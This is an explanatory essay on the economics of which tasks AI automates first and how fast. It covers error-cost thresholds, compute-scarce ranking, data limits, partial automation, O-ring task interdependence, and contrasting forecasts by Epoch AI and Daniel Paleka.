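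The condition is slightly too strict, because people make mistakes too. If the clerk misdirects one payment in 50,000, that adds $40 to the cost of using a person. The system then needs an error rate of only about 1 in 35,000, which it still misses, though by a smaller margin.

A good automatic check reduces both the time spent checking and the chance of error, which is a large part of why tasks in software and mathematics were automated early. But automating a task may bring little benefit if the rest of the process is slow. Searching for flaws in open-source code is well suited to automation, yet users gained little from many of the flaws found because patches were slow to arrive.

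When a task is automated also depends on who is harmed by mistakes. The bank would lose its own $2 million, but when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, most of the harm falls on the patient. The chatbot's company may therefore offer a service that would fail the test if the company had to pay for that harm. Likewise, the people killed by a mistaken airstrike are not the ones who saved time by using AI to choose the targets. Uses like these can spread before their benefits outweigh their total harm and expense.

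Saving money is one of several reasons to automate. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) separates cases driven by cost from cases driven by capability, where AI can do something that was too hard or possible only on a small scale. It adds a category for safety, where the aim is to get people out of dangerous or degrading work even if the machine is not much cheaper. Another category covers reversals, when quality falls below what customers will accept. Klarna, for example, went back to hiring support staff because it had counted the wages it would save but underestimated the cost of poor answers.

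### When compute is scarce

AI companies have a limited amount of compute, so using it for one task means not using it for another. The running cost of a task, treated so far as a fixed price, is then its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same compute. A company that cannot do everything worth doing should rank tasks by saving per unit of compute rather than total saving.

The next table is also invented. The saving is what remains after checking and errors but before paying for compute. The bug search is the same as before.

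| Task | Saving | Units of compute | Saving per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a routine letter | $20 | 1 | $20.00 |
| Searching for a bug | $3,850 | 500 | $7.70 |
| Building a small app | $10,000 | 4,000 | $2.50 |

At 30 cents a unit, all three tasks are worth doing, and the app saves the most. If only 4,000 units were left, they would be enough for either one app, which saves $10,000, or 1,000 letters and six bug searches, which together save $43,100. Customers competing for the compute would push its price up. The app would stop being worth doing once the price passed $2.50 a unit, and the bug search once it passed $7.70.

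The ranking can change quickly. If a new model needs only 100 units for a bug search, the saving per unit rises to $38.50 and the search overtakes the letters, even though wages haven't changed. The same would happen if each letter turned out to need $15 of a lawyer's time, leaving a saving of $5 a letter. A forecast based on how much a task is worth will miss such changes.

Developers also use compute for work that brings in no customers, such as training the next model. OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem than the prize was worth, and didn't intend to collect it. Ranking tasks by how much they save customers would not have put this problem near the top.

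High pay is an imperfect guide to which tasks are automated first. Replacing an hour of better-paid work saves more money, but that work also tends to use more compute. Anthropic found that conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the lowest-paid third. Users took 1.53 times as many turns and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, which together account for nearly all of the difference. Differences in the mix of outputs people ask for, such as more apps and fewer explanations, account for about 44% of the link between wages and tokens.

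Conversations about higher-paid work tend to use more tokens, which offsets much of the advantage of high pay when compute is scarce. Marketing managers earn about 2.2 times as much as editors, but conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens, so their pay per token is slightly lower. Pharmacists are an exception, with high pay and very short conversations. A company short of compute might therefore put pharmacists' questions near the top if it ignored the harm a wrong dose could do. These comparisons are rough, because nobody measured how many hours each conversation saved, and a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model.

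### Work that growth cannot do without

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the same idea of scarce compute to the long run. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. The model then shows which of this work society would hand over to AI.

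The order in which tasks are automated depends on whether they are bottleneck or supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods, science and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it at a bounded price. Examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

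Suppose AI ran the power stations and factories while only people could deliver goods. Output would grow until deliveries held it back, the price of a delivery would climb, and eventually it would be worth spending compute on deliveries as well. All bottleneck work ends up automated in this way. Live music doesn't have to be automated, because the economy can grow much richer without more concerts.

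Pay in this economy depends on how much compute a worker saves. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce $2 of value elsewhere, the hour is worth $100. It stays near $100 however rich the economy becomes, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Their combined pay is still higher than before AI, because if it were lower, workers could do better by setting up their own economy without AI. This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and it could fail if AI also competed with people for land or energy.

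The model has two possible paths to this end, with different orders of automation:

- **Compute is the limit.** AI could already do more tasks than there is compute to run them. Among the tasks that people with a given skill can do, those that need the least compute go first. An hour of the same person's time is worth the same whichever task it goes to, so the task that needs the least compute gives the largest saving per unit. Workers move over to their remaining tasks gradually.
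- **Capability is the limit.** There is plenty of compute, and firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. The order follows the dates of technical discoveries, and pay can jump up or down when a task goes.

Restrepo expects the actual path to mix the two. Neither gives much weight to confidential records, rigid procedures or habit, which seem to have kept many clerks from using AI in 2026 even where it could have helped.

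The distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work does not predict which tasks will be automated first. Customer support is listed as supplementary, yet companies tried to automate it before almost anything else because it was cheap to attempt. Bottleneck work must eventually be automated for growth to continue, but supplementary work can be automated earlier if it passes the cost test.

In the model, if the economy has less knowledge than its research capacity would support, science should at first get a larger share of compute than in the long run, because each discovery makes all later production more efficient. This allocation is best for society as a whole. A company that pays for the compute keeps only part of the benefit of a discovery, so it may well choose differently.

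### Tasks with too little data

An AI system also needs examples to learn from, and *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) treats these as the main constraint. In its model, doing a task produces data specific to that task, though some of it also helps with similar tasks. The data never goes out of date. More data makes an AI system better at a task, but with diminishing returns. In the paper's numerical examples, productivity rises with the data raised to the power 0.2, so doubling the data makes the system only about 15% more productive.

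This makes the last part of automation very slow. The share of tasks that people still do eventually falls in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1 − η), where η is the strength of returns to data. If η is 0.2, the power is −0.25, and the human share halves each time the total elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people still did 10% of tasks after ten years, they would do 5% after 160 years.

The slowness depends on the assumption that the amount of machinery is fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy in their model reinvest in computers and robots, data and machines reinforce each other, growth speeds up without limit, and AI takes over all tasks within a finite time. The long tail therefore describes an economy that accumulates data but not machines, whereas AI companies have been buying computers as fast as they can.

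The model is more informative about the order in which tasks are automated than about the speed. Suppose a few closely related tasks, such as those in software, have plenty of data, and AI's progress on one helps it a lot with the others but little with the rest of the economy. AI takes over these tasks first. Strengthening the links among them can delay automation everywhere else. The better AI gets at software, the more a company gives up by using its compute on anything else, so AI has to be better at other work than it would otherwise need to be before it takes that work over.

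A task that AI cannot do at all produces no such data. Farboodi and colleagues call this a "cold start", which companies get around by paying lawyers, doctors and bankers to make or label examples. They think recordings of people at work may eventually serve the same purpose. If so, workers would be helping to train the AI that replaces them, and tasks that leave a complete digital record would have a head start. Programming had the best record, because programmers had published their code and the corrections to it for decades. In drug discovery and robotics, each example requires someone to run an experiment or move a robot arm.

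No single company has a good reason to speed up the automation of tasks that have little data, because the examples it produces also help its competitors. Where tasks can't easily replace one another, a planner who accounted for this benefit to competitors would move compute to the neglected tasks earlier than the market does.

### Why firms stop halfway

The condition at the start of this section treats automation as all or nothing. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, instead let the firm choose how accurate an AI system to buy. They assume that the work a person no longer has to do rises with the system's accuracy, and that each extra step in accuracy costs more than the one before. People do whatever is left. If L is the labour bill, δ the share of the work that AI could in principle do, r the part of that share it does do, and κ the cost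 of the system, then the firm pays

L × (1 − δ × r) + κ

Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on staff who read scans, and 60% of their work is looking at images. (All figures here are invented.) A system that does 70% of the looking costs $150,000 a year, so the hospital pays $580,000 in wages and $730,000 in total. A system that does 95% of it costs $600,000 a year. Wages fall to $430,000, but the total rises to $1.03 million, more than the hospital paid without AI. The cheaper system is the better choice and will remain so unless prices change.

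If ten hospitals share the cost of development, each pays $60,000 for the better system. That brings each hospital's total cost to $490,000, compared with $595,000 for the weaker system, so near-complete automation becomes the less expensive option.

Li and colleagues estimated how much work is worth automating with computer vision, software that interprets images. They used 420 tasks from 263 American occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate each task has to be. For individual firms, about 11% of the work, measured by pay, would be worth automating, usually by automating only part of a task. If one supplier could sell the same system to the whole economy, much more would be worth automating, and firms that adopted it would usually automate most of the task. The estimate leaves out any benefit from systems that do the work better than people.

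Developers of general AI systems are closer to the shared case, because they spread the cost of one model over hundreds of millions of users. That should make complete automation more common than the 11% suggests. But a general model often needs extra work before it is accurate enough for a particular use, and the study did not measure how much that work costs for language models.

It can also be cheaper to give AI a step that a person does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as steps in a fixed order, where AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose a job has three steps, and a person can do each for $10. AI can do the first and last for $1 each, but the middle one takes it many attempts and costs $12. Each time AI hands over its work, somebody spends $5 checking it. If AI does all three steps, the middle one costs $2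 more than if a person did it, but the work needs one check instead of two, which saves $5.

If a person does the middle step, there are two handovers and the total cost is $22. If AI does every step, there is one handover and the total is $19. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step, even though a person could do that step for less. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in existing use, where AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. This helps explain why programmers came to hand over whole jobs, including the parts that agents do clumsily. It also means an exposure score can mislead by counting the steps that suit AI without considering whether they are next to each other.

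### Tasks that depend on one another

In most jobs, doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. A well-argued contract is worth little if it names the wrong company. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect. Its title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The model assumes that the value of a job's output equals the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, that a worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks, and that a machine does any task it takes over at a fixed quality.

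Suppose a job has four tasks and an eight-hour day, and the quality of each task equals the hours the worker spends on it. Without machines, each task gets two hours, and the output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has eight hours for the other three. The table shows the output with a fairly poor machine, which does each task at a quality of 1.5, and with a good one, which does each at 3.

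| Tasks automated | Output with the poor machine | Output with the good machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 28 | 57 |
| 2 | 36 | 144 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 4 | 5 | 81 |

The poor machine is worse than the worker at all four tasks, but using it for two of them more than doubles output because the worker can concentrate on the other two. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. The good machine does all four tasks better than the worker originally did, but it is still best to leave one to a person, who can then spend the whole day on it.

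The good machine also shows why adoption can be sudden, even after years of gradual improvement in the machine. Suppose it costs 60 units of output to automate each task. Automating one task adds only 41 units, so it isn't worthwhile, but automating three adds 200 units at a cost of 180. A firm that considers one task at a time would therefore automate nothing, while a firm that reorganises the whole job would automate three-quarters of it at once.

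A worker whose job is automated except for one task can end up better paid, because the value of everything the machine does depends on that task. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, connects this with Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI takes over 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. This happens only if customers want more of the product. If each lawyer can serve ten times as many clients but the number of clients stays the same, most lawyers will have nothing to do.

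There is little evidence so far of higher pay. Danish workers who used chatbots earned no more by the end of 2024 than they would have without them, though chatbots took over few whole tasks. The changes at Anthropic fit the model better. As agents did more of the work, employees spent more of their time reading and deciding, much as the last task takes up more of the time in the example.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas argues that jobs made up of only a few tasks are most at risk because they should attract more investment in automation. If a company spends $10 million to automate one task, it gets a far larger return when that task is the last one left in the job, because it can then stop paying the whole wage. Imas is therefore more worried about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, who get high scores for exposure to AI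 but have seven or eight different tasks.

This prediction has a mixed record. Data entry is one of the narrowest office jobs and has high observed exposure, but programmers have much broader jobs and even higher exposure. Truck driving is also narrow, yet people still drove nearly all trucks in 2026. The long history of driverless cars suggests that the motive to automate a narrow job may be strong for years before the technology is good enough.

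### Does ordinary work come before research?

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the money and disruption from AI would come from ordinary work. Theirs is the most detailed objection to the expectation that science will be the first great use of AI.

From 1988 to 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, companies' research and development (R&D) accounts for around 0.2 percentage points of that, and Epoch AI estimates a similar amount for public research. Together, they make up about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

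The size of the economic gain also affects which tasks are automated first. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on the labour of researchers. Economists estimate that 10% more labour would raise output by about 6%, which Epoch AI puts at around five times the effect of 10% more R&D. Even if research caused all the productivity growth that extra equipment and labour don't explain, 10% more R&D would raise output by only half as much as 10% more labour. Companies also have less reason to automate research than its value to society would suggest, because other firms copy the results and take part of the profit.

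Research is also hard to automate because researchers do much more than reason. They handle equipment, work with colleagues and keep long projects on track, as Epoch AI's list of a medical scientist's tasks was meant to show. An AI system that could do all of that could also do most other jobs, so a large share of ordinary work should be automated before any researcher's whole job is. The essay argues that AI research is no exception, because experiments need compute as well as ideas, and a shortage of one can't easily be made up with more of the other. This would limit how much AI could speed up its own improvement.

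The growth figures come from a world in which human researchers were scarce, so they may be a poor guide to one in which a company can run 10,000 AI researchers at once. They also measure income, and a cure for a cancer may be worth far more to patients than it adds to output.

The market for ordinary work is 20 times the size of the market for research, but the value of automating each also depends on how much of it AI can do. If AI can take over 2% of ordinary work and 40% of researchers' work, the two shares are worth the same. Research also tolerates failure well, because one good idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, while a payroll has to be right every month. Research has fewer rules about who may do it than medicine or law. And a government that fears a rival may want research on weapons and computer chips before it wants cheaper accounting.

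The essay also treats a job as either automated or not. Most AI use in research automates only part of a job, and helping a scientist get results twice as fast matters even if no scientist has lost a job.

By late 2026 it was possible to compare each part of the argument with events:

| Claim | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research contributes little to growth | Not testable yet, since growth statistics lag and discoveries take years to reach products |
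| The money is in ordinary work | Partly right. Office assistants and coding tools sold well, and AI's mathematical discoveries earned almost nothing directly |
| Spending on labour shows where AI will go | Poor guide to the order. Programmers use AI far more than their small share of the workforce would suggest |
| Whole researchers are hard to replace | Holds, though whole support workers proved hard to replace too |
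| Ordinary jobs go first | Not so far. AI settled famous mathematical problems before it displaced any large share of workers |

The argument relies most on the third row, management. If AI went where the most wages were, management would be one of its largest uses, because managers hold 7% of American jobs and are among the best paid. But total wages don't show how much of the work somebody can check. Anthropic found that managers made up 23% of the people in its survey, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers probably use Claude for other things, such as writing and analysis. Many people in the survey said AI lacks judgement and the ability to manage others.

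Mathematics is the clearest case against Epoch AI's prediction about the order of automation. It is pure reasoning, needs no laboratory, and has results that can be checked perfectly, so none of the reasons Epoch AI gave for research being hard to automate applied to it. They did apply to drug discovery, which still requires experiments on cells and trials in patients. The argument would have been more accurate if it had separated research that needs experiments from research that does not. Its claim about whole jobs may still prove right. American unemployment was still low in mid-2026, so the waves of displacement it expected had not arrived, and nobody had automated a whole research profession either.

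Any verdict on whether AI research or other work is automated first is uncertain, because programming, the biggest commercial success of general AI, could count as either. Writing a program is AI research at an AI company but ordinary work at a bank.

### A later and more abrupt change

Daniel Paleka gives nearly the opposite forecast in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), based on what AI companies want rather than what customers would pay for. He argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research because success would speed up all its later work. Other skills are worth working on only if they help the company raise money or attract staff. In 2025 the industry was also too small to have many priorities, so the only competent agents it had produced were for coding.

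According to Paleka, AI systems improved at everything together between about 2019 and 2023, as developers trained them on ever more text from the internet. Since then, developers have chosen particular skills and built training exercises for them. AI research gets constant attention, so its automation proceeds steadily. He expected teachers and novelists to notice little for some time, then see a lot change quickly once the companies had finished automating their own work and turned to other fields. In the meantime, he also expected a year or two in which public models could do much more in those fields than anyone had got them to do.

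Economic theory gives this forecast some support. In Farboodi and colleagues' account of a software-like core, the better AI gets at the core, the longer other work waits to be automated. Agent use at Anthropic also fits the forecast, since it was far heavier in the research departments than in the company as a whole.

However, the claim that other work would have to wait looks too strong. Paleka makes an exception for skills that earn money, and that exception has grown very large. Anthropic's revenue and share offering gave it enough money to pursue many priorities. Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, neither of which tests AI research, rose steeply within about a year. Models also gain skills that nobody aimed for, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws.

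In 2026 people used AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Paleka expected this gap because developers would not bother to draw out the models' full ability, but surveys of workers suggest that obstacles in customers' workplaces matter at least as much. Developers can fix their neglect with one release, but customers' habits and rules take longer to change, which makes an abrupt change in how people use AI less likely even if the models improve suddenly.

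The two forecasts disagree most about speed. Epoch AI expects AI to take over jobs bit by bit over several years or even decades, while Paleka expects a jump. The cost condition and the O-ring model suggest that both could be true in different places. A firm that has to test 335,000 payments before trusting a system will change slowly, however good the next model is. If one release removes all of a firm's remaining obstacles, the firm may hand most of a job to AI in a month. Its staff may have had little warning, because until then each new tool had only made them more productive.
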